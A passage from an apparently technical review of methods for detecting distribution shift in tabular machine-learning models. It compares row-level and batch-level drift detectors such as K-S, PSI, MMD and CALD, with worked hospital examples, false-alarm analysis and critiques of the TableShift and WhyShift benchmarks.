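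4. Combine three distances. The first is the average distance to the ten nearest examples over all columns. The second is the same distance measured only along directions that separate the known classes. The third is the Mahalanobis distance in the model's internal representation. A distance gets less weight the more it differs between steps 1 and 2. If a step 1 score exceeds a step 2 score with probability 0.5, the weight before normalising is 1. At 0.65 it is 0.7, and at 0.9 it is 0.2.
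5. Find a, the share of listings whose class the model still predicts with more than 90% confidence when their seller is missing from the examples.
6. With v for the combined distance, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and u for the calibrated confidence score, which is high when confidence is low, calculate

s = (v + a·u) / (1 + a).

If v = 1.5, u = 0.5 and a = 0.4, the final score is 1.7/1.4 = 1.21. The distances always get at least half the weight, and the confidence gets little weight if the model is rarely sure about new sellers.

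The third step puts the four scores on one scale so that they can be added, and it helps in choosing a threshold. If an operator flags listings above the 95th percentile of one score's reference, about 5% of ordinary listings from new sellers should trigger a false alarm, provided the new sellers resemble the old ones. The step cannot improve any single score's AUROC, because percentiles leave the order of the rows unchanged apart from ties.

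### How much the calibration gained

Wu and colleagues designed CCD on one set of trials and tested it on other trials with different entities. The table gives averages over the 14 tables.

| Detector | AUROC, random split | AUROC, new entities | FPR95, new entities | Lowest AUROC on any table, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCD | 0.865 | 0.818 | 50.3% | 0.488 |
| TabPFN's unsupervised outlier score | – | 0.749 | 54.9% | 0.341 |
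| Nearest neighbours, tuned | 0.752 | 0.744 | 64.8% | 0.478 |
| Mahalanobis, internal representation | 0.856 | 0.736 | 59.9% | 0.506 |
| Maximum softmax | 0.676 | 0.566 | 68.1% | 0.131 |

The researchers mainly compared CCD with the nearest-neighbour score, after tuning the number of neighbours to make that score least sensitive to new entities. CCD did better on 12 of the 14 tables (p = 0.0012). TabPFN's outlier score had a slightly higher average than the nearest-neighbour score. CCD did better than TabPFN's score on 10 tables, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.17).

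CCD is also unreliable. To catch 95% of the unknown-class rows, it would flag about half of the ordinary rows from new entities, and on its worst table it did no better than chance. Its performance also depends heavily on which class is treated as unknown. When that was the second-smallest class, CCD's average fell to 0.689, compared with 0.641 for the tuned nearest-neighbour score.

The researchers removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without the confidence score, the average fell by 3.3 points, and without the distance along class-separating directions it fell by 2.4. Weighting the distances equally lowered it by only 0.7. None of these variants replaced the new-entity reference with one from familiar entities, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from holding entities out and how much from adding several scores together.

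The same team designed the method and the benchmark, and no independent group appears to have replicated the results. The preprint also omits the proofs of its theoretical claims, including the claim that step 1 gives a valid reference. That claim assumes exchangeable groups, meaning that the old and new entities are independent draws from one population. In the team's tests, sensitivity estimates from the example rows did agree well with sensitivity measured on new entities (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across tables).

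The assumption fails for most feature-value splits. If the hospital trains on patients under 65, holding out some of them shows how another group of younger patients would score, but not how an 80-year-old would. The reference also depends more on the number of entities than on the number of rows. A table with 2,000 listings from eight sellers contains only eight examples of what a new seller looks like, and one unusual seller could determine the 95th percentile.

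### Choosing the label for a split

Whether rows from an unseen group should be flagged depends on how the model will be used. *Beyond IID* makes a similar point about test splits, using two analysts who work with the same transactions. One looks for fraud in past records and can test a model on random rows, while the other wants to block fraudulent payments as they arrive and has to test on later rows. An online marketplace constantly gains new sellers and can't have staff review every listing they post, so flagging every row from a new seller would be impractical. A hospital whose model was trained only on adults can reasonably flag children and refuse to use the model on them.

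The tester has the outcomes for the held-out rows, so a benchmark can base the label on the measured shift gap. In Ulmer and colleagues' study, the gap for emergency admissions was large enough that flagging them would have been useful. If the model works as well on the held-out group as on ID rows, flagged rows are false alarms, and the tester should report how many there are instead of treating a high AUROC as a success. The tester should judge the group as a whole, since a model can predict a single patient's outcome correctly by luck.

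A hospital deciding whether to use a model on a new group usually lacks outcomes for that group, so the medical researchers prefer to defer. A tester who doesn't know which policy the hospital will follow can add an unknown class to the held-out group and report the AUROC under both rules.

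## Comparing alarms that test a whole batch

A batch-level alarm pools many rows, so it can detect shifts that no row-level detector could. Simulated splits can show how often it detects a shift, but they show how often it raises a false alarm only if the tester includes unshifted batches. With enough rows, even an alarm that rarely goes off on unshifted batches can react to real shifts that barely affect the model's accuracy.

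### Four tests on the same shift

Suppose the hospital keeps 10,000 earlier patients as its reference sample, 20% of them aged 65 or over. After the care home opens, half of the next 100 patients are 65 or over. The table has 20 features.

The statistic D of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) test is the largest difference, at any age, between the two samples' shares of patients younger than that age. If the ages within each group are distributed as before, the largest difference is at 65, where it is 80% minus 50%, so D = 0.3. With n reference rows and m new rows, the probability of a gap at least this large without any shift is about

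p ≈ 2 · exp(−2D² · nm/(n + m)),

which is 4 in 100 million here.

The hospital would run this test on all 20 features. At a 5% significance level for each, 64% of unshifted batches would trigger at least one false alarm if the features were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so the hospital raises an alarm only if at least one feature has a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

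The population stability index (PSI) divides a column into bins, usually ten with equal numbers of reference rows. With p_b and q_b for the shares of reference and new rows in bin b,

PSI = Σ_b (q_b − p_b) · ln(q_b / p_b).

Eight of the ten age bins lie below 65 and two above, so the PSI is (0.5 − 0.8) ln(0.5/0.8) + (0.5 − 0.2) ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.42. Teams usually compare the PSI with a fixed threshold instead of calculating a p-value. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) calls 0.2 the standard industry threshold.

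Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a kernel k, a similarity that is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ for reference rows and y and y′ for new ones,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)].

Suppose age group is the only feature and the similarity between a younger and an older patient is 0.61. Then MMD² = 0.874 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.803 = 0.07. To judge whether this is large, the tester pools the two samples, randomly splits the rows into two new samples of the original sizes many times, and counts how often the new samples give a value at least as high.

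MMD can detect new combinations of values, which tests on single columns miss. For example, the reference patients might be half younger women and half older men, and the new patients half younger men and half older women. Each column looks the same in both samples, so K-S and PSI detect no shift. If the similarity is 0.61 between patients who differ in one column and 0.61² between those who differ in both, MMD² is (1 − 0.61)² = 0.15.

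A tester can also run the K-S test on the model's predicted probabilities or a detector's scores, which replaces 20 tests with one or a few. In the hospital that records only fever, the confidence score is lower for patients without a fever. They make up 80% of the older patients and 50% of the younger ones, so D = 0.3. The K-S test is sensitive to changes in either direction, so it can detect this shift even though the same score had an AUROC of only 0.35 on single rows.

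Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton compared most of these approaches in *Failing Loudly* (2019), which all the later studies in this section cite. They shifted sets of small images, reduced each image to fewer numbers, and applied K-S tests with a Bonferroni correction, MMD, a chi-square test on predicted classes and a test based on a domain classifier. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues repeated the K-S and MMD experiments in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) and got results that differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, so the benchmark is reproducible. However, the findings may not carry over to tables, which mix numbers, categories and identifiers, whereas pixels all share one numeric scale.

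### How batch size changes the result

A K-S p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a shift, while PSI estimates the shift's size. The evidence grows with the number of rows, so a large enough batch triggers the K-S test on almost any difference.

The table shows the smallest D that raises an alarm with 10,000 reference rows and a correction for 20 features. The third column gives the share of older patients that would produce this D. The last column gives the resulting rise in error for a model that predicts "no pneumonia" for everyone, using the earlier pneumonia rates of 10% and 40%.

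| Rows in the batch | Smallest D that raises an alarm | Share aged 65 or over (20% in the reference) | Rise in the model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.26 | 46% | 7.8 points |
| 100 | 0.18 | 38% | 5.5 points |
| 500 | 0.08 | 28% | 2.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 26% | 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 23% | 0.8 points |

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a shift of a given size. If the share of older patients rises from 20% to 30%, the gap at age 65 exceeds the alarm level in about 3% of batches of 100, 78% of batches of 500 and over 99% of batches of 1,000. A published detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without the batch size.

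PSI has the opposite weakness. In a large batch it stays close to its true value, so a rise in the share of older patients from 20% to 25% gives about 0.014 no matter how many more rows are added. It reaches the 0.2 threshold only when the share is about 40%, and by then the error has risen by 6 points. In a small batch, PSI can exceed the threshold by chance. If there is no shift, it averages about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m) for B bins. With ten bins and a large reference sample, this is 0.18 for 50 rows and 0.018 for 500.

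A hospital can require both a small p-value and a minimum size of shift before raising an alarm. If it can tolerate a 5-point rise in error, age should trigger an alarm only when D exceeds 0.05/0.3 = 0.17. This works only for columns whose effect on the error is known, and simulated splits are one way to measure that effect.

### Thirty days of monitoring

Even a test with a 5% false alarm rate becomes a nuisance if it runs every day. Over 30 independent days, it raises 1.5 false alarms on average and has a 79% chance of raising at least one.

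Singh measured this with the Adult census data. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh ran five detectors on a batch of rows drawn at random from the reference data. The detectors were K-S, PSI, MMD, least-squares density difference (LSDD) and a domain classifier. LSDD estimates the difference between two densities directly, and the domain classifier raises an alarm if its AUROC reaches 0.6. The table gives the number of days with a false alarm, averaged over five runs.

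| Detector | 50 rows | 100 rows | 150 rows | 200 rows | 500 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| K-S | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The PSI results at 50 rows fit the calculation above. About 35% of unshifted ten-bin columns exceed 0.2 by chance, so with 14 columns an alarm is almost certain every day. At 100 rows, the same calculation predicts alarms on only about 7 days, but PSI raised them on 29. Columns with many rare categories probably cause the extra alarms, since Adult's country of origin column alone has about 40 categories.

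The published tables don't support Singh's conclusion that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms. The rows for the standard and corrected versions of K-S, LSDD and MMD are identical at every batch size. An uncorrected K-S test on 14 independent columns would raise an alarm on about 15 days in 30, so the figures labelled "standard" probably already include a correction. Singh also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

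For the detection test, Singh gradually increased everyone's age over ten days. The outcomes are then wrong for the new ages, but the detectors don't use outcomes. The table gives the share of those days with an alarm, for batches of 200.

| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-S | 30% | 68% | 86% | 90% |
| PSI | 40% | 66% | 74% | 84% |
| LSDD | 8% | 48% | 64% | 74% |
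| Domain classifier | 0% | 0% | 28% | 46% |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MMD did worst because its kernel uses distances over all 14 columns, so a shift in one of them changes the similarities only slightly. A lack of scaling may have made this worse. Singh's list of preprocessing steps doesn't mention scaling, and Adult has a sampling-weight column with values in the hundreds of thousands, which would dominate unscaled distances. The result is a reason to be careful with default settings rather than evidence against MMD. It also depends on shifting a single column, which is the kind of shift K-S is well suited to detect.

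Pullu and colleagues found the reverse in a table of about 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, to which they added artificial drift. They tested 11 columns, including identifiers and an artificial outcome. K-S with a Bonferroni correction raised an alarm on every part of the data, drifted or not. They attribute the constant alarms to the identifier columns combined with the way they sampled the two sets. If the reference sample contains low record numbers and the new batch high ones, D is 1 for that column regardless of the other columns.

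A fast approximation of MMD did much better. With an alarm threshold calibrated on undrifted data, it detected 80.4% of the strong drift and raised false alarms on 3.2% of the rest, averaged over four types of drift. When the drift changed the outcome in fewer than 0.6% of rows, neither this test nor its closest competitor could reliably detect it. These tests used the artificial outcome as well as the features, so the figures may overstate how much drift a monitor without labels would detect.

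### Testing for shift on held-out groups

Bouvier and colleagues used their seven category splits to compare scores as batch alarms. They scored every row, drew 100 bootstrap samples (random samples with replacement) from the held-out group, and compared each sample's scores with those of the ID test set using a K-S test at the 5% level. The table shows the share of samples in which the test detected the shift, averaged over the datasets and ten random seeds.

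| Score | Shift detected |
|---|---|
| Distance to the ten nearest training rows | 0.956 |
| Ensemble of ten networks, epistemic uncertainty | 0.932 |
| Ensemble of ten networks, total uncertainty | 0.899 |
| CatBoost, epistemic uncertainty | 0.895 |
| Random forest, calibrated confidence | 0.877 |
| Multilayer perceptron, calibrated confidence | 0.812 |
| Logistic regression, calibrated confidence | 0.489 |

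These figures are much higher than the AUROCs of the same scores on single rows. The perceptron's calibrated confidence had an AUROC of 0.459 but detected the shift in 81% of samples, partly because the K-S test detects a fall in uncertainty as well as a rise.

Bouvier and colleagues call the measure accuracy, but they describe drawing samples only from the shifted data, so it measures power, and an alarm that always went off would score 1. They also don't state how many rows each sample had. The distance score's lead over the best ensemble score is small, and an average of 0.956 could come from six tables with perfect detection and one at 0.69. The distance score may also use true labels, which is another reason for caution.

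Unshifted samples are easy to add to the experiment, but they give misleading results if they are bootstrapped. A K-S test assumes that every row is an independent draw from the population, while a bootstrap sample repeats some rows of a limited set and omits others. If the tester splits the ID test rows into halves, bootstraps one half at its full size and compares the bootstrap sample with the other half, the difference between them has 1.5 times the variance that the test assumes, and the false alarm rate is about 17% instead of 5%. Drawing rows without replacement from a large pool, with no reuse between batches, avoids this problem.

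### Tracking the model's error with a moving window

Mougan and Nielsen test whether a monitor's output rises and falls with the model's error as their 50-row window moves along the thirds splits. They standardise the monitor's values and the model's mean squared errors, then average the absolute difference between the two over the outer thirds. A lower score means the monitor tracks the error more closely.

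Their own monitor, Doubt, refits the model on bootstrap samples. It builds each row's prediction interval from the spread of the refitted models' predictions and from their errors on rows left out of each sample. Wider intervals imply larger errors. The errors add the same width to every row's interval, so intervals are wider only where the refitted models disagree more. MAPIE is an existing method for prediction intervals, and "prediction shift" is a K-S test on the model's outputs.

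| Monitor | Linear regression | Poisson regression | Decision tree | Random forest | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI on inputs | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| K-S on inputs | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Prediction shift | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MAPIE | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Doubt | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

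As a rough guide, two unrelated normally distributed series would score 1.13, while scores of 0.71 and 0.50 correspond to correlations of about 0.6 and 0.8. Doubt has the best average for five of the six models, but it leads K-S by 0.03 for decision trees and gradient boosting and by 0.04 for neural networks. The standard deviations across datasets range from 0.10 to 0.38. For random forests, K-S did much better than Doubt (0.50 against 0.74), although Mougan and Nielsen describe the two as on par. A forest already averages many trees, so refitted forests probably make similar predictions even where all of them are wrong.

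Mougan and Nielsen also conclude that K-S and PSI easily identify a shift but fail to detect when performance degrades, "giving too many false positives". But they didn't measure false positives, since they set no alarm threshold and counted no alarms. In their experiment, K-S also tracked the error about as well as Doubt for several models.

The moving window would make false alarms hard to count in any case. Fifty consecutive rows of a sorted table cover a narrow range of the feature, even when they come from the middle of the training data. For example, a window of patients aged 50 to 51 differs greatly from a training set aged 45 to 60. Even in the smallest of the eight tables, every such window has a D of at least about 0.35 on the sorted feature, above that table's 5% alarm level of 0.22. A K-S test would therefore correctly raise an alarm on every window of training rows, because each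 one is a shifted batch. To count false alarms, the tester should shuffle held-out rows from the middle third before dividing them into batches.

The better evidence for their argument comes from an artificial table with three columns, one of which has no effect on the outcome. When they varied that column alone, K-S scored 1.39 and Doubt 0.34. An input test cannot take into account which columns the model uses, while a monitor based on the model's predictions can be unaffected by changes in an irrelevant column.

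Standardising the scores also relies on the average and spread of the whole series, including the shifted rows, which a deployed monitor wouldn't have on its first day. The experiment tests whether a monitor's value changes with the error, but a team would still have to decide which value justifies retraining the model.

### Alarms on shifts that do little harm

*When to Trust a PFN* measures both kinds of mistake, missing harmful shifts and raising alarms on harmless ones. It tests tabular foundation models on 14 datasets, seven of them ordinary tables, with shifts made from real groups:

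- **Adult:** men to women.
- **Diabetes readmission:** emergency to planned admissions.
- **Credit default:** university graduates to people with postgraduate degrees.
- **Folktables (census income):** one set of US states to another.
- **Bank marketing:** calls from May to August 2008 to calls from October and November, after the collapse of Lehman Brothers.
- **Heart disease:** a clinic in Cleveland to one in Hungary.
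- **Covertype:** forest at 2,000 to 2,500 metres to forest above 3,000 metres.

The study's own detector, calibrated anchor-loss disagreement (CALD), asks how easily the model can be made to contradict itself.

1. Set aside 128 labelled ID rows as an anchor set.
2. Take an unlabelled batch of 128 ID rows and record the model's predictions for it.
3. Adjust the model's final layers for 50 steps, rewarding correct predictions on the anchor set and predictions on the batch that differ from the recorded ones.
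4. Record the model's loss on the anchor set, then restore the original model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 different ID batches.
6. Do the same with a new batch, and raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the 50 recorded losses.

The loss falls further when the batch lies away from the anchor set, because the model can then change its predictions on the batch with little effect on its anchor predictions. When the batch resembles the anchor set, those changes also spoil the anchor predictions, so the loss stays high.

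The error control doesn't assume any particular data distribution. If the new batch comes from the same distribution as the 50 calibration batches, its loss is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking, and the researchers prove that the false alarm rate is at most 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee requires a learning rate fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover the main experiments, where the researchers chose a rate for each dataset partly by using the shifted data. They report that a fixed rate works about as well.

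The table shows the percentage of shifted batches that raised an alarm, averaged over ten runs, with each threshold set to give about 5% false alarms on ID batches. The first row gives the drop in accuracy, where a negative number means the model did better on the shifted rows.

| | Adult | Diabetes | Credit | Folktables | Bank | Heart | Covertype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop (points) | −9.4 | −2.3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 15.6 | 83.5 |
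| MMD | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| K-S on predicted probabilities | 100 | 60 | 24 | 29 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Maximum softmax | 100 | 36 | 45 | 47 | 100 | 74 | 100 |
| CALD, TabPFN | 0 | 92 | 100 | 2 | 98 | 71 | 100 |
| CALD, TabICL | 0 | 100 | 24 | 58 | 100 | 71 | 100 |

MMD detects every shift, so its alarms don't help a team decide whether to act. CALD is better, but it also raises an alarm nearly every time on the diabetes and bank data. It raises no alarm on Adult because its test is one-sided. The anchor loss clearly separated men from women there, but it moved in the direction CALD doesn't test for, probably because the model is more confident about women, whose incomes are easier to predict. On heart disease, where accuracy fell by 15.6 points, CALD missed 29% of batches.

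The study explains why no monitor that uses only features can match harm perfectly. With w for the importance weight and ℓ for the model's error (1 if wrong, 0 if right), the drop in accuracy is

Δ = E[(w − 1) · ℓ],

averaged over the training distribution. In the care home example, this is 0.8 × (0.625 − 1) × 10% + 0.2 × (2.5 − 1) × 40% = 9 points. Rows that the model gets right have ℓ = 0, so a shift that only changes how common they are does no harm, although MMD or a K-S test detects it as easily as any other. In a simulation with two features, CALD also raised alarms when the researchers moved the inputs by 2.1 standard deviations along the boundary between the classes, which doesn't affect accuracy.

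The threshold for calling a shift harmful needs as much care as the detectors. The study's threshold of 4.84 points is √(ln 20 / 1,280), the largest drop that chance would plausibly produce with 1,280 rows in each sample. It depends on the number of rows, not on how many extra mistakes a hospital or bank can accept. With 5,000 rows it would be 2.4 points, and if the measured drops stayed the same, the credit, Folktables and bank shifts would count as harmful. Many of the "false alarms" on these tables would then be correct. Testers should set the threshold according to how serious the errors are and use enough rows to measure the drop precisely.

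### Estimating the error without labels

In principle, a monitor that estimates the model's error avoids false alarms from harmless shifts, because it raises an alarm only when the estimate is too high. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed averaged thresholded confidence, described in the first section, which estimates the error as the share of new rows whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

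The method can be badly wrong even under pure covariate shift. In the care home example, the model has an error of 16% on the reference patients, and its uncertainty matches the true error rate in each group, 0.1 for younger patients and 0.4 for older ones. Older patients make up 20% of the reference sample, so the method has to count 80% of them as above the threshold to reach 16%. When half of the patients are older, it estimates an error of 40%, but the true error is 25%. Averaging the uncertainty instead gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 25%.

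Averaging works here only because the uncertainties are also accurate for the new patients. Both methods fail in the fever example, where the tester deleted the age column.

| Example | True error | Thresholded confidence | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, age group kept | 25% | 40% | 25% |
| Fever only, age deleted | 48% | 12% | 24% |

In the second case, the model is more confident about the older patients, so both estimates fall below the 30% error among younger patients, and a monitor that relied on either would not raise an alarm.

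Bouvier and colleagues tested thresholded confidence on their seven splits. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true drop in performance, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain confidence | After isotonic calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Random forest | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| CatBoost | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 7.9 | 9.1 |
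| Logistic regression | 8.0 | 9.6 |

Calibration made the estimates worse for all six models, even though it is meant to make confidence more accurate. Isotonic calibration gives many rows the same probability, so there may be no threshold with the right share of test rows above it.

Bouvier and colleagues don't report the average size of the shift gap, which is the error a monitor would make if it always predicted no drop. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether an error of 1.6 points is any better than ignoring the shift. Because Bouvier and colleagues deleted the splitting features, some of the errors may also come from changes in P(Y|X) rather than from the method.

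## What simulated splits show about shifts met in deployment

When a model moves to another state or city, P(Y|X) often changes along with the inputs. Splitting the data on a feature's value leaves P(Y|X) unchanged as long as the model sees that feature. A monitor that uses only the inputs can therefore do well on simulated shifts and miss most of the accuracy lost in a real one. Nearly all comparisons between simulated and recorded shifts concern predictive models. The little evidence on detectors suggests that the size of their scores doesn't carry over from simulated to recorded shifts, and that their ranking is only partly preserved.

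### How TableShift chose its splits

The shifts in TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner and colleagues, fall between artificial and recorded ones. Each of its 15 tasks splits a real dataset by one column, chosen to imitate a plausible deployment, such as extending a tutoring program to new schools or applying a model to disabled people when the survey it was trained on excluded them. The table shows how much accuracy tuned gradient-boosted trees lost on each task.

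| Task | OOD rows | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct in a tutoring program | Ten schools | 34.5 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Applicants with a poor outside risk rating | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 14.5 |
| Low degree-completion rate | Six types of college | 11.2 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 6.3 |
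| Sepsis within six hours | Patients over 47 hours into intensive care | 6.1 |
| Hospital readmission | Patients admitted through the emergency room | 5.9 |
| Raised blood lead in children | Poor households | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Everyone except white non-Hispanic people | 4.5 |
| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | 4.4 |
| Long stay in intensive care | Medicare patients | 3.4 |
| Voting | Southern US states | 2.6 |
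| Food stamps | One US region | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school education | 1.3 |
| Income | New England | 1.3 |

Accuracy fell in all 15 tasks because Gardner and colleagues selected splits that lowered it. Where a table had an obvious split, they used it if the tuned trees lost at least one point. Otherwise they looked in the literature for a column linked to real shifts, held out each of its values in turn and kept the split with the largest drop. They repeated this until they had a split that was both plausible and harmful.

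This rule makes harmful shifts look more common than they are. For the readmission task, the researchers tried various of the table's 21 admission sources before choosing the emergency room. Suppose the drops for the 21 sources are normally distributed with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 3. A source picked at random would give an average drop of 1 point, but the largest of the 21 drops would be about 6.7 points. A hospital that starts receiving patients from a new source should expect a drop closer to 1 point.

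The rule also excluded a recorded shift. The sepsis data comes from two hospitals, but splitting by hospital caused no drop in performance for the tuned models. Gardner and colleagues instead split on time in intensive care, a numeric feature, at the 80th percentile, and performance dropped by 6.1 points.

This choice is reasonable for comparing predictive models, because a method for reducing drops can only be tested where drops occur. It is a poor basis for testing alarms, because an alarm that went off on every batch would be right on all 15 tasks. A tester who wants to count false alarms should therefore keep the splits that Gardner and colleagues rejected. The drop on the voting task is also uncertain. It is 2.6 points with a standard error of 1.6, so its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

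### What the accuracy drops measure

Over the 15 tasks and 19 types of model, ID and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. Gardner and colleagues infer that improving a model on ordinary data is likely to improve it on shifted data too. That may hold on average, but on the home-equity task several methods tied for the highest ID accuracy, 74.5%, and had only 43.1% on the OOD rows. CatBoost had 72.7% and 58.2%. Judging by the width of the published confidence intervals, the ID test set had about 260 rows, so those methods classified about five more ID applicants correctly than CatBoost did.

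ID accuracy and the change in outcome frequency explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy partly because some of the models apparently gave the same answer for every row. The OOD accuracy of such a model can be calculated from its ID accuracy and the outcome frequencies. On the blood-lead task, all 12 methods scored 97.1% on ID rows and 92.0% on OOD rows. A model that predicts "no raised lead" for every child would get these scores if 2.9% of the better-off children and 8.0% of the poor ones had raised lead. The published change in outcome frequency, a squared difference of 0.0026, matches this gap of 5.1 points. The same check works for the home-equity methods whose accuracy fell from 74.5% to 43.1%.

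Squaring the difference also removes its sign, so the measure is the same whether an outcome becomes more or less common. It tracks the drop in accuracy in TableShift partly because accuracy fell in every task there. On the Adult split by sex, accuracy rises.

Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the drop and conditional shift, but their measure of conditional shift couldn't have revealed one. They train a network on ID data and calculate the distance between its hidden-layer activations for ID and OOD rows. The calculation doesn't use the outcomes of the OOD rows, so this is another measure of input shift. Its correlation with their covariate-shift measure was 0.99, though that figure depends almost entirely on two intensive-care tasks with values in the tens of billions on both measures. The researchers call these measures approximate and the findings exploratory. A tester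 has to use the OOD outcomes to find out how much of a drop comes from a change in P(Y|X).

### Shifts between states, cities and years

Liu and colleagues' testbed, WhyShift, takes its rows from three tables of US census survey data, one of traffic accidents and one of taxi rides. They trained 22 algorithms, each with 200 settings, and used the method of Cai and colleagues to divide the best gradient-boosted model's performance drop into a part due to changes in the inputs and a part due to changes in P(Y|X). Six of their seven main shifts are recorded ones. They simulated the other by sampling, because they wanted a strong covariate shift and the recorded shifts mostly involved P(Y|X).

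| Shift | Outcome | Drop (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Oregon | Severe traffic accident | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| New York City to Bogotá | Taxi ride over 30 minutes | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| California to Puerto Rico | Income over $50,000 | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
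| Mississippi to Hawaii | Change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Younger to older Californians (simulated) | Income over $50,000 | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last column shows how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old data. The line predicts well for the simulated shift but fails almost completely between California and Oregon, so choosing a model by its ID accuracy would work well on the simulated split but help little in Oregon. The shift most like the simulated one is the change over seven years within New York, but that is a single case.

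Liu and colleagues conclude that conditional shift is common in tabular data, and suspect that missing columns are the cause. They write that 169 pairs of places or years lost more than 8 points of accuracy, and that shift in P(Y|X) accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of them and over 60% of it in 70.2%. But 169 is the number of all possible pairs in the six recorded settings: 50 for each of three tables covering the US states, 13 for accidents, and 3 each for taxis and years. Neither percentage is possible with 169 pairs. Both fit 41 and 33 pairs out of 47, so the number that lost more than 8 points may be much smaller. Their introduction gives a third figure, 80%. All three figures support their conclusion, but none covers shifts that lowered accuracy by less than 8 points.

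The researchers also compared their recorded shifts with five demographic splits common in other studies, including splits of Adult and a table of criminal records. In each, they trained on the largest group by sex and race and tested on the smallest. Relative regret, the excess error compared with a model trained on the new data, was small in all five and generally larger in the WhyShift settings. Splitting one population by sex and race therefore seems a poor guide to how a model will perform in a new place, where unrecorded circumstances also change.

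Part of that contrast comes from selection, because Liu and colleagues chose one target per setting to represent a wide range of conditional shifts. For California, they chose Puerto Rico from 50 possible targets. TableShift's income task uses the same census survey and a similar threshold, but it trains on every region except New England and tests on New England. Accuracy falls by 1.3 points there, compared with 10.3 points from California to Puerto Rico. How much accuracy drops depends heavily on which place is held out and how many places the training data covers.

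### What a monitor without outcomes misses

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, write the change in a model's average error as the sum of two parts. Let Z₀(x) be the average error on rows with inputs x in the old data and Z₁(x) the same for the new data, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new data. With ℓ for the error on a row,

E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

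The bracketed part is the effect of the new inputs alone. A perfect estimator that assumes covariate shift gives exactly this part, because computing it requires no new outcomes. The final term is the effect of the change in P(Y|X), which the estimator always leaves out. In the fever example with the age column deleted, the bracketed part is 24% − 30% = −6 points and the final term is 48% − 24% = +24 points.

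The WhyShift shares roughly indicate how much such an estimator would miss, although Cai and colleagues' method divides the drop slightly differently. On the simulated age shift, it would predict the whole drop of 11.2 points, so testing it only on that split would reveal no error. In New York in 2017 it would predict 5.6 of 6.4 points, in Oregon 8.6 of 21.6, in Puerto Rico 1.1 of 10.3 and in Bogotá none of 16.1.

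A batch test on the inputs would probably flag Puerto Rico, because its workers differ from California's in the recorded features. But it would also flag a place with Puerto Rico's mix of jobs and schooling and California's pay, just as it would Puerto Rico, even though the model would lose only about a point there.

A modest number of labels from the new place helps, especially if the team knows where to collect them. To find the largest conditional shift between California and Puerto Rico, Liu and colleagues weighted the rows so that both places had the same mix of inputs, as Cai and colleagues do. They then fitted an income model to each weighted set, fitted a shallow decision tree to the difference between the two models' predictions, and looked for the branch where the models differed most.

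For gradient-boosted trees, this branch contained college-educated people who worked about 35 hours or more a week in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled rows from this group to the training data improved accuracy in Puerto Rico more than adding 250 random rows. Liu and colleagues call the result preliminary. A monitoring team could use the same search to decide whose outcomes to check first, though the search requires some labelled rows from the new place.

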